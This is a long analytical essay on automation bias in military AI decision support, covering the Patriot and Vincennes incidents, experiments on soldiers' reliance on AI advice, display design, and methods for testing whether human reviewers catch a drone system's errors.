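During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misclassified two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Patriot crews shot both down, killing three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) attributes the mistakes to the Army as much as to the crews. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, in which a person had to confirm the engagement, and that person did so relying on the system's identification.

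A correct system can fail to prevent a disaster. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

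The Navy ran Aegis very differently from how the Army ran Patriot. Several sailors worked on identifying each radar contact, even when the system could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. It also told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it had not replied correctly. Crews who are taught to doubt a machine still have to be taught what to assume instead, and the manual taught them the more dangerous assumption.

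The crew of the Vincennes may have missed correct information from Aegis rather than rejected it. The 2024 study says they "did not seem to recognize the information", although people often cite the case as one of humans overruling a machine that was right, and Kahn and her co-authors describe it that way in their 2026 paper. If the crew never took the data in, more trust in Aegis might not have saved the airliner. Similarly, a drone operator might decline a proposed look or miss the proposal while handling two others, and the log entry could be the same. Persuading the operator that the software is reliable would help only with proposals the operator noticed and declined.

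The two disasters show that neither the Army's habit nor the Navy's was safe in itself. Two cases are not enough to tell how often crews trust a system too much or too little, partly because nobody keeps a similar record of the times a Patriot crew was right to defer to the system.

### Planning where the sensor goes

Frame, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) studied route planning for intelligence gathering in *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance*. This task is much closer to the collection manager's than a missile crew's decision whether to fire. Planners have to weigh the advantages of different paths while conditions change, and the difficulty depends on time limits and where the places of interest are. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman moved the problem to dispatching long-distance lorries in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, where participants carried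 out a quality check on four scenarios.

Over-reliance is harder to define when software recommends a route than when it identifies an aircraft. An aircraft is friendly or hostile, so a recommendation about it is right or wrong. A recommended route might save twenty minutes of flying but skip the house an analyst most wanted to see. Whether accepting it is a mistake depends on how much the house matters, which the software may have no information about. Most of the experiments on military identification rely on counts of how often people "followed wrong advice", a measure that is therefore of limited use for collection planning.

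An error of omission is easier to recognise. A collection manager might compare the three routes on the screen and never ask about a fourth that passes the house. To test for this, an experimenter would have to leave the best route off the screen and see whether anyone asked for it.

### A little experience with AI

There is much more evidence on identification. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

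In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and the person could keep their first answer or switch. In the survey, the experimenters described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going through it. They randomized all of this, including whether the advice was right.

The researchers expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with experience, because people who know a little about a subject often overestimate how much they know. Their index of "AI background" combines factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more background, and fell to 16% among those with the most. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19%, 29% and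 22%.

The curve supports the prediction about reliance, but it does not show on its own which group relied on AI the right amount, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. People got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. It is sensible for someone that close to guessing to switch to the answer of a system described as extensively tested. But the description did not reflect the quality of the advice, which was wrong about as often as it was right, and the participants had no way to know that.

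A figure in the paper's appendix is better evidence about judgment. It covers only the switches that changed whether an answer was right. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of these switches corrected a wrong answer in those with low AI background, compared with nearly 70% in those with high AI background. So people with more background seem to have been more selective about when to switch, not just more sceptical.

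But nobody assigned people their backgrounds at random, and those with programming experience may differ from the rest in many other ways. The curve therefore doesn't establish that an introductory course would move a force's operators into the over-reliant middle of the curve, or that an advanced course would move them out of it.

### Cadets who mostly kept their answers

Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer themselves by checking the aircraft against a guide.

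| Response to advice from an AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right advice, as a share of these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows show much the same behaviour. The second row covers all rounds, including those with correct advice. The adjusted rates in the third row cover only rounds with wrong advice, which were about half of the total, so the percentages are roughly twice as high. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

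Kahn and colleagues call the measure in the last row "algorithm aversion" and conclude that the two groups did not differ in it. That conclusion is doubtful. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, people left their answers unchanged in roughly nine out of ten of those rounds. The figure is so high that it appears to include everyone who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

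In an invented example, two groups of 100 people each receive correct advice. In the first group, 80 people already have the right answer, and 10 of the other 20 switch to it. In the second, 50 already have it, and 10 of the other 50 switch. In both groups 90 people keep their answers, but the first group has rejected half of its corrections and the second four-fifths. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, so the cadets and the public may well have differed in how readily they accepted corrections even where their figures in the table are equal.

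The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate soldiers' distrust of the system from confidence in their first answers. The figure therefore does not establish that soldiers reject nearly half of all good advice, although it could easily be quoted that way.

The finding about wrong advice is stronger, but the reason for it is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI made the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many more people. The researchers argue that the comparison still holds because the task had not changed and the average person would still know little about AI. The three-year gap is still a serious weakness in a study of how familiarity affects reliance. Only 45% of the cadets contacted took part, and the cadets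 were mostly men while the public sample was mostly women. In the adjusted analysis, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice, so it is unclear what explains the cadets' advantage.

The cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. In the comparison group, the description of the testing made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and in service it would be a good habit. But it also means that well-trained officers will believe a claim that software has passed its tests, so a force that makes the claim too easily will mislead them.

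The cadet experiment did not test errors of omission. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the results do not show what people do when a machine gives no advice. This may be the more important question for a drone that filters hours of video.

### Soldiers and a replica of a real system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to a real strike decision than the studies of aircraft identification, in which people judged pictures of aeroplanes. The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting, then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of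 collateral damage.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer, ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The team found no evidence of automation bias, and the gap between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract makes a slightly weaker claim, that features explaining the recommendation reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

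The study seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers defer to machines, because its participants were military personnel, its interface imitated a real one, and its sample was large. Shereshevsky is right that legal writers have often asserted automation bias in targeting without evidence, and he acknowledges that this is a single study with clear limits.

People who approve fewer strikes when software recommends them may still approve too many. Suppose, using invented figures, that participants approved 70% of strikes recommended by officers and 55% of identical strikes recommended by software. If both sources were equally reliable, the gap would reflect aversion to the machine. But if only 40% of the strikes were justified, participants would have approved too many from either source. A finding that soldiers prefer a human adviser therefore doesn't establish that they would catch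 the software's mistakes. It also doesn't rule out that a unit under pressure would approve recommendations quickly and uncritically, as some reports from Gaza have alleged.

An Australian experiment found neither deference to a machine's advice nor aversion to it. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in control of a simulated remote gun. Each watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those vision software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to how often participants decided correctly. The object the stranger held did affect their decisions,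 and in one set of clips they did worse when it was a camera than when it was a rifle.

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have ignored the labels because the researchers had told them the labels could be wrong, and people may prefer what they can see for themselves. The estimates were also imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

It also matters that participants could check the label at a glance, because it was on the same screen as the person holding the object. The operator of the invented drone cannot check the label "launcher" that way, because a building hides half of the vehicle. Lyell and Coiera found over-reliance mostly where checking was difficult. Skitka's students had gauges that were easy to read, but other tasks competed for their attention. A drone operator could easily face both problems, with a picture that is hard to interpret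 and several others waiting.

### What happens outside the laboratory

None of these experiments tested people working a night shift in a ground station with a commander waiting for an answer. It isn't clear which way those conditions would change the results, because tired people might rely on the software to save effort or dismiss its messages to get through the queue.

In *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress*, 48 American servicemen spent two days with half their normal opportunity for sleep and half the food they needed. Their scores on a test of tactical decisions fell by only 1.7% on average. This suggests that two days of such stress need not ruin judgment, but the test did not involve advice from a machine, and deployments last much longer.

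An aid can do harm even when people don't overtrust it, because reading it takes attention. *Supporting dynamic change detection* reports a simulated ship-defence task in which participants with an extra tool for noticing changes classified aircraft about as accurately as those without it, but hostile aircraft hit their ship significantly more often. This was probably because the tool gave them one more thing to monitor. Proposals for another look could have a similar effect on an operator who is already watching a convoy, even if every proposal is sound.

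Orders can also affect how much operators rely on a machine, separately from any bias of their own. Patriot crews had a standing instruction to keep the system in automatic mode, unlike participants in a survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a force could tell its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault would lie with senior officers rather than with a biased operator. An outside observer would see rapid approval in either case, and an investigator who interviews only the operator may miss the instruction.

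The experiments also contained far more wrong advice than a working system should produce. The 3.9% figure for cadets depends on the advice being wrong about half the time. If the software were wrong in one round out of ten and the cadets' habits did not change, they would follow wrong advice in less than 1% of rounds. But people seem to become less watchful when automation is consistently accurate, so an operator who has seen a month of correct labels may be less watchful than a cadet who has seen ten aircraft.

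Such experiments are good at isolating causes. Because Horowitz and Kahn assigned the descriptions at random, they could show that calling a system well tested makes people more likely to follow it, whatever its real accuracy. The military studies also show that people do not always defer to a machine, but they do not provide an error rate that a force could use in a safety case for its drones.

In *Black Box Warfare*, aversion was strongest where the possible harm was greatest. If that pattern also holds when less harm is possible, operators will be much less wary of a proposal to move a camera for another look than of a proposal to strike. They may approve nearly all such camera proposals, and the label attached to each would then enter the targeting process when people are least suspicious of it. No experiment described here has tested this.

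### When more acceptance makes decisions worse

Reducing people's aversion to a machine's advice can also lead them to accept more wrong recommendations. In an invented example, 80 of a machine's 100 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. At first, people accept 48 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. After the designers add explanations, people accept 72 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Overall acceptance rises from 52% to 88%, a sharp fall in aversion.

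Whether greater acceptance is an improvement depends on what the machine recommends. If it recommends strikes, and a wrongful strike counts as a loss of 10 against 1 for a missed target, the total loss rises from 72 to 168. If it recommends another look, a refused useful look might count as 1 and a wasted look as 0.1, and the same change in behaviour reduces the loss from 32.4 to 9.6. Evidence that explanations increase acceptance is therefore not enough to decide whether to add them to a targeting display.

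Explanations could raise acceptance by helping people check a recommendation, or only by making it sound convincing. Suppose a drone mistakes a lorry's folded mast for launch tubes. If it outlines the supposed tubes in a picture, the operator can see the mistake. A statement that the vehicle matches known launchers in length and colour gives the operator nothing to check, since a lorry may match too. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

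To tell these effects apart, researchers have to report separately how often people accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. Judgment has improved if the gap between the two rates widens. In the invented case, acceptance rose from 60% to 90% for right recommendations and from 20% to 80% for wrong ones. The gap shrank from 40 percentage points to 10, so people had become worse at telling good advice from bad, even though they used more of the good advice.

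These two rates are harder to measure among a force's own operators than in an experiment, where the experimenter knows which aircraft were hostile. If an operator accepts a recommendation to look again, the new pictures may show what the vehicle was, but if the operator refuses, the vehicle often drives away unidentified and nobody learns whether the refusal was a mistake.

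## Designing the display, training reviewers and testing that they catch errors

A force can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing in recommendations whose right answers it already knows. The test is fair only if the screen gives reviewers information they can use to check each recommendation. So far, the operator in the invented case has had only a clip, a position, a label, a score and a proposal.

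### What a collection recommendation should show

A more useful message would have six parts. The wording in the middle column is invented.

| Part of the message | What the operator might read | Support for showing it |
|---|---|---|
| The question the look would answer | Are there launch tubes on the half of the vehicle behind the building? | Mostly argument |
| The evidence so far and its age | One infrared still, 4 minutes old. One radar contact, 9 minutes old. | Experiment for the sources, with a warning. Argument only for the age |
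| Rival explanations | Drilling rig with a folded mast, or lorry carrying pipes | One experiment on a related prompt, with mixed results |
| The result that would change the decision | Mast: stop tracking. Tubes: keep tracking and study the building. | Argument only |
| The cost of looking | The second drone leaves a convoy for 25 minutes. | Argument only |
| What the system has not examined | The far side of the vehicle, and the building | Experiments, which show that the wording can do harm |

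People who check without a clear question tend to check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants often missed the defect while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks, never produced the evidence that would have exposed it, or misread that evidence. This is a reason to state the question, although the study did not test whether stating it would have helped.

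Listing the evidence by source can make reviewers less likely to catch a machine's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of them saw only its overall verdict. The other half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. This second group followed right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). They treated agreement between the two separate verdicts as proof that the AI was right, although the researchers had picked the cars so that it was equally accurate whether those verdicts agreed or not. Seeing the verdicts conflict made no difference to people's decisions.

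A drone operator could be reassured when a radar contact and a camera label both suggest a launcher. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate results only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict and what it means for the system's reliability. This suits collection recommendations because a conflict between sensors is often the reason to collect more intelligence. The operator still needs to know where each piece of evidence came from, since two reports based on the same video count as one. The screen should therefore always list the source and age of each piece of evidence, but should not show a column of ticks for sensors that agree.

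The case for showing reviewers how old the information is rests on argument alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes timeliness among the conditions that information must meet for a supervisor to notice a problem, which seems uncontroversial.

The nearest evidence on presenting rival explanations comes from AI-assisted writing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think harder about an AI's plan. People missed the fewest errors when the prompt asked them to examine the plan's assumptions, and the most when it asked "what if". A bare list of alternatives closely resembles a what-if prompt, so it may be better to state the assumption behind the label. For "launcher", the display could state the assumption that the long object on the roof is a tube and not a mast. The software cannot write that line for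 a type of object missing from its list of labels, so an analyst who knows the district should list in advance the objects that are commonly confused.

The case for showing operators which result would change the decision, and what would be given up to get it, rests on the arithmetic of the value of information. An operator who knows neither cannot judge whether another look is worthwhile. None of the experiments described here tested showing either one on a screen. The software may also have data showing that the second drone is over a convoy but not how exposed the convoy is, in which case the collection manager has to add what would be lost by diverting the drone.

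The evidence for the last row is the strongest and the most worrying. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients whose breathing failure could have up to three causes. For causes that the AI got wrong, the clinicians' decisions were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its prediction. When the system withheld the prediction and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician, accuracy was 55%. But the clinicians then failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI.

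The clinicians had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction meant neither yes nor no. Even so, some may have read it as "no", or thought mainly of the causes that the AI did display. An operator could likewise read "building: not examined" as "building: nothing there". "Nobody has checked the building for people" is harder to misread, but that wording also needs testing. Experience with such tools may help. The rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used them before and by 13 among the others, but the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

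How people react to an adviser that sometimes gives no advice also depends on how knowledgeable they think they are. In a personal finance experiment, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, withheld advice at random. People who considered themselves knowledgeable then accepted more of the advice they did get, apparently because they had fewer disagreements to resolve. People who didn't consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less. A display that suits a veteran analyst may therefore make a new operator less willing to accept advice, so designers should test it with both.

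A display alone cannot ensure effective oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a list of four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. A display mainly provides the second. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence (weak bias) from people who have seen that evidence and follow the machine anyway (strong bias). Putting the mast in plain view helps with weak bias but does little for an operator who sees the mast and still approves the label.

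### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants. One of the more promising remedies in the review is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received it with an explanation or a measure of uncertainty. They also liked these designs less, so operators' preferences may be a poor guide to which display best prevents errors.

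Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer has drawbacks. In a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall, but its wrong answers influenced them more. Those who answered first tended either to stick to their answer when the AI disagreed or, when it agreed, to trust it too much in later cases. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three methods of forcing people to think for themselves all failed to reduce bias.

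For the vehicle beside the building, the method seems worth the few seconds it takes. The operator sees the picture without the label, types "launcher", "something else" or "can't tell", and then sees what the software concluded. Kahn and colleagues used the same order with the West Point cadets. The operator's answer is not fully independent, because receiving a message already suggests that something is there. Mixing in some pictures that the software dismissed would weaken that hint. For a request to turn the drone's own camera, the procedure would take more time than it could save by preventing a mistake.

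Explanations help less than their popularity suggests. When Mishra and colleagues added written reasons to the AI's verdicts on cars, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without reasons, a difference that could easily be chance. Decisions improved slightly, but only because the AI was usually right and people agreed with it more. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti review, radiologists received heatmaps marking the areas that had influenced the AI. The maps helped when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest.

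A set of five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. That may be why the Israeli targeting experiments, in which explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, had better results than most. A drone's display should therefore make checking easy, and it should show the full, unmarked frame next to any outlined detail so that the operator doesn't look only at what the software has outlined.

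Showing reviewers the software's confidence also may not improve their decisions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists saw an AI's estimated probability of each disease and did no better on average. They gave the estimates too little weight. They also overlooked how much of the AI's information they already had, so they partly double-counted evidence from images that both had used. A drone operator checking an image the software has just labelled is in the same position. If the force has collected the data, the screen could at least replace the raw score with a track record, such as "of 100 vehicles with this score in this district, 11 were launchers", though this suggestion rests on argument rather than test results.

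The value of a second independent reviewer depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. In a hypothetical example, each reviewer catches 60 of 100 wrong labels. If their misses are unrelated, 16 errors get past both of them. But if 30 of the 100 are so convincing that anybody would miss them, about 31 get past both, and the second reviewer adds 9 catches instead of 24. Also suppose that either reviewer can reject a label and that each wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If those mistakes are unrelated, the pair will reject 19% of good labels. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments on searching for rare objects have had mixed results on whether a second searcher helps. The second reviewer should at least not see the first one's answer or the software's label, and ideally should have another source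 to consult.

Training works better when it addresses specific errors than when it stresses responsibility. In one staff-selection study covered by Romeo and Conti's review, people checked more when told that the AI could make errors, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. First impressions also affect how people use a system. People who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training with cases known to be wrong.

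The effect of one such lesson fades quickly. In the programming study, 12 of 24 people dealt correctly with a hidden defect that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 did when a single correct task came in between. The groups are small, but the steep drop suggests that the effect of an annual course with a few startling examples will have worn off by the second week, so reviewers have to keep encountering known errors during ordinary work.

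### Telling a good reviewer from a lenient one

Suppose the software issues 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. The table compares four invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones caught | Good ones rejected | Approved | Share of approvals that are wrong | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 90 | 850 | 4.7% | 87.0% |
| Lenient | 10 | 9 | 981 | 9.2% | 90.1% |
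| Rejects at random | 15 | 135 | 850 | 10.0% | 78.0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 90.0% |

The careful reviewer has an approval rate of 85%, but so does one who rejects at random and so adds nothing. A rate of 98.1% might belong to the lenient reviewer, or to an excellent one who caught all 19 errors made by better software. A high approval rate should therefore prompt a test of whether the reviewer catches errors, because the rate alone cannot show this.

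The share of right decisions is even more misleading, because it ranks the careful reviewer below someone who approves everything. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) address this problem in tests of people who work with AI assistants. For each test item, they estimate in advance how often a candidate would succeed using the easiest strategy available, such as submitting the AI's own answer, and call this success rate the item's "AI floor". Here the floor is 90%, so a score near 90% is no evidence that the reviewer checked anything.

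As with explanations, testers need separate rates for wrong and good recommendations. Peh and colleagues analyse checking tasks in this way with *signal detection theory*, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the general willingness to reject. The usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(share of wrong ones rejected) − z(share of good ones rejected)

where z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The careful reviewer rejects 60% and 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. The lenient one rejects 10% and 1%, which gives about 1.0, and both the random rejecter's shares are 15%, which gives 0. The lenient reviewer is therefore somewhat worse at spotting errors and also far more reluctant to reject anything. Practice with difficult pictures might improve the first. The second may come from an order to keep the queue moving, and no amount of practice will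 fix that.

Whether a force should prefer the careful or the lenient reviewer depends on what they are approving. Suppose the recommendations are labels that feed into a targeting decision, and approving a wrong one counts as a loss of 10 while rejecting a good one counts as 1. The careful reviewer's total loss is then 490 and the lenient one's is 909. If the recommendations are requests to move a camera, and a wasted look counts as 0.1 while a refused useful one counts as 1, the totals are 94 and 18, so the lenient reviewer is much better. Testers should therefore score the two kinds of decision separately. They should not ask reviewers to rate their own performance, given how confident the programmers were.

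### Planting known errors

Outside an experiment, a force rarely learns which recommendations were wrong, so it has to plant some that it knows to be. Airports already do something similar. Their X-ray machines project stored pictures of guns and bombs onto images of real luggage, and the security officer then learns whether they spotted the threat. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

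Even a perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that a reviewer rarely misses errors. A reviewer who misses a share *p* of errors like those planted in the test would still catch all 30 with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* reaches 9.5%. Catching all 30 therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 9.5%. A single miss out of 30 raises that limit to about 15%. With 300 planted errors and no misses, the limit is about 1%. When there are no misses, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of planted errors.

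It is hard to test one reviewer on 300 planted errors. If a reviewer handles 200 recommendations a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, 30 planted errors take about eight working days and 300 take 75. Ten reviewers could together cover 300 in about eight days. If they caught them all, their average miss rate would probably be below 1%, but each reviewer would have been tested on only 30.

These limits apply only to errors like the planted ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from one airport, and 34% of the images showed visible flaws or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners there had caught 88% of the projected threats. If they caught every flawed or unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the others. A drone unit would have the same problem if it pasted drilling rigs into old video.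 The software's real mistakes from earlier months are better errors to plant, if the reviewers have not seen them before.

Large errors are also easier to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A test with only obvious errors would overstate a reviewer's ability to catch them, so the planted errors should range from a bus labelled as a launcher to a rig that would make an analyst hesitate.

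Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are made to wait before answering. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets, the students found more of the real targets, with hardly any more false alarms. A later experiment in the series indicated that the students improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback.

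The gain came mostly with targets that resembled the planted ones. When people searched for two different letters, the benefit for each rose with how often the researchers had planted it. If every planted target is a drilling rig, reviewers will become good at spotting rigs but may do no better with buses. If a unit plants errors for a month, records a good score and then stops, the score will overstate how watchful its reviewers are afterwards. Planting a changing mixture of errors all year makes more sense.

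Testing reviewers with wrong labels also doesn't show whether they notice targets the software missed. To check this, testers can remove the software's marking from a launcher in recorded video and see whether anyone reports the launcher. They should expect worse results than with wrong labels, because Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which people found it harder to notice that an AI had missed a target than that it had raised a false alarm.

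An error planted in a live targeting system to test a reviewer could change a drone's course or give an analyst a false label, so the system must withdraw it as soon as the reviewer decides, before either can happen. Reviewers may also start to dismiss odd but real messages as tests. Using recorded video on a separate screen avoids both problems, but reviewers then know they are being tested.

### Skill without the software

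An operator who mostly confirms labels gets little practice at identifying vehicles. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference may erode the ability to make complex assessments unaided. Romeo and Conti's review includes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The study did not follow anybody over time, so it does not show how quickly skill fades, but it does suggest that a force will rely most on experience when the software fails.

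Operators' scores with the software on can hide a decline in their own skill, because good labels make up for it. Peh and colleagues measure a person's own understanding with the AI switched off. A drone unit could do the same by having each operator review an hour of unlabeled recorded video a month and comparing the results with that operator's earlier ones. If the unaided score falls while the aided score holds steady, the operator is coming to depend on the software. New operators should learn to identify vehicles before they see any labels, since otherwise they have no unaided skill to maintain. The evidence for these measures is thin, but the sessions take little time and also prepare the crew to work when the software fails.

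### Tired reviewers, new software and independent testers

A reviewer who does well at ten in the morning with an empty queue may do badly at the end of a night shift. In a study in Romeo and Conti's review, people who had less time to decide after seeing an AI's suggestion stayed closer to it, while people who had more time to look beforehand relied more on their own judgment. Tests should use the real queue and the real time limits, and testers should report results by hour of the shift. If a unit catches 60% of planted errors in its first hour and 30% in its last (invented figures), an average of 45% would not show which hour needs attention. Whether to add staff or reduce the number of messages is a separate decision.

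Every software update puts reviewers' earlier test results in doubt. An update may remove the errors that reviewers have learned to spot, introduce others, or change what a score of 70% means. Car makers set a poor example. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 study of automation bias describes drivers who receive new driver-assistance features over the air with written notes and no exam. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because their controls might not prevent misuse, the remedy was another over-the-air update, with an optional text summary. The study recommends that organisations create and maintain qualification standards for users.

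Peh and colleagues argue that test designers must recalibrate their items whenever the model changes. A force that updates its software monthly cannot run a 75-day test each time, but it can run the new version on its stored pictures within hours, list the errors that the old version did not make, and give reviewers a short test on those. Until the reviewers pass, the unit can require a second reviewer for labels that might lead to an attack.

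The developer could run the tests because it knows the software best, but it has an interest in selling it. The unit knows the district, but its commander may want speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) recommends that the Pentagon's AI office fund data and evaluation support teams at the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in each region or field. These teams would be close enough to the work to create realistic planted errors. But they would also help develop and deploy the systems, so the people who score the reviewers should not be those who promised the system would work.

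Some of the work has to be done centrally because of its scale. The main American decision-support system, Maven Smart System, had 20,000 active users by 2025. Planting 300 errors for each would require six million, though not all of them review targets. A central office could maintain the library of past errors, and local teams could choose those that fit their district. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that, under the 2026 defence act, a Pentagon team is to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Unless that framework also covers the people who review a model's output, a model could pass the assessment even if the crew using it approves everything it recommends.

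Reviewers who are rewarded only for catching errors will reject everything, and those rewarded for speed will approve everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that throughput measures should not harm the careers of people who override a system. Testers need a minimum passing score that everyone has agreed on beforehand and the authority to suspend the software's use when a unit falls below it, because a commander in the middle of an operation will always have a reason to delay.

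## Confirming what the drone says it has found

In the invented tests, one in ten of the software's recommendations was wrong. But when a unit searches for something rare, most of the software's flags can be wrong even if it misidentifies very few of the vehicles it examines. Staff therefore need ways to confirm a flag before anyone treats the object as a target.

### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

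Suppose 10,000 vehicles use the roads of a region and 50 of them are rocket launchers. A detector flags 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. A second, independent check then confirms 90% of the launchers that reach it and 10% of the false alarms. (These numbers are invented, and the fractions in the table are averages.)

| Stage | Launchers | Other vehicles | Share that are launchers |
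|---|---|---|---|
| On the roads | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| After the detector | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| After the second check | 42.75 | 9.95 | 81% |

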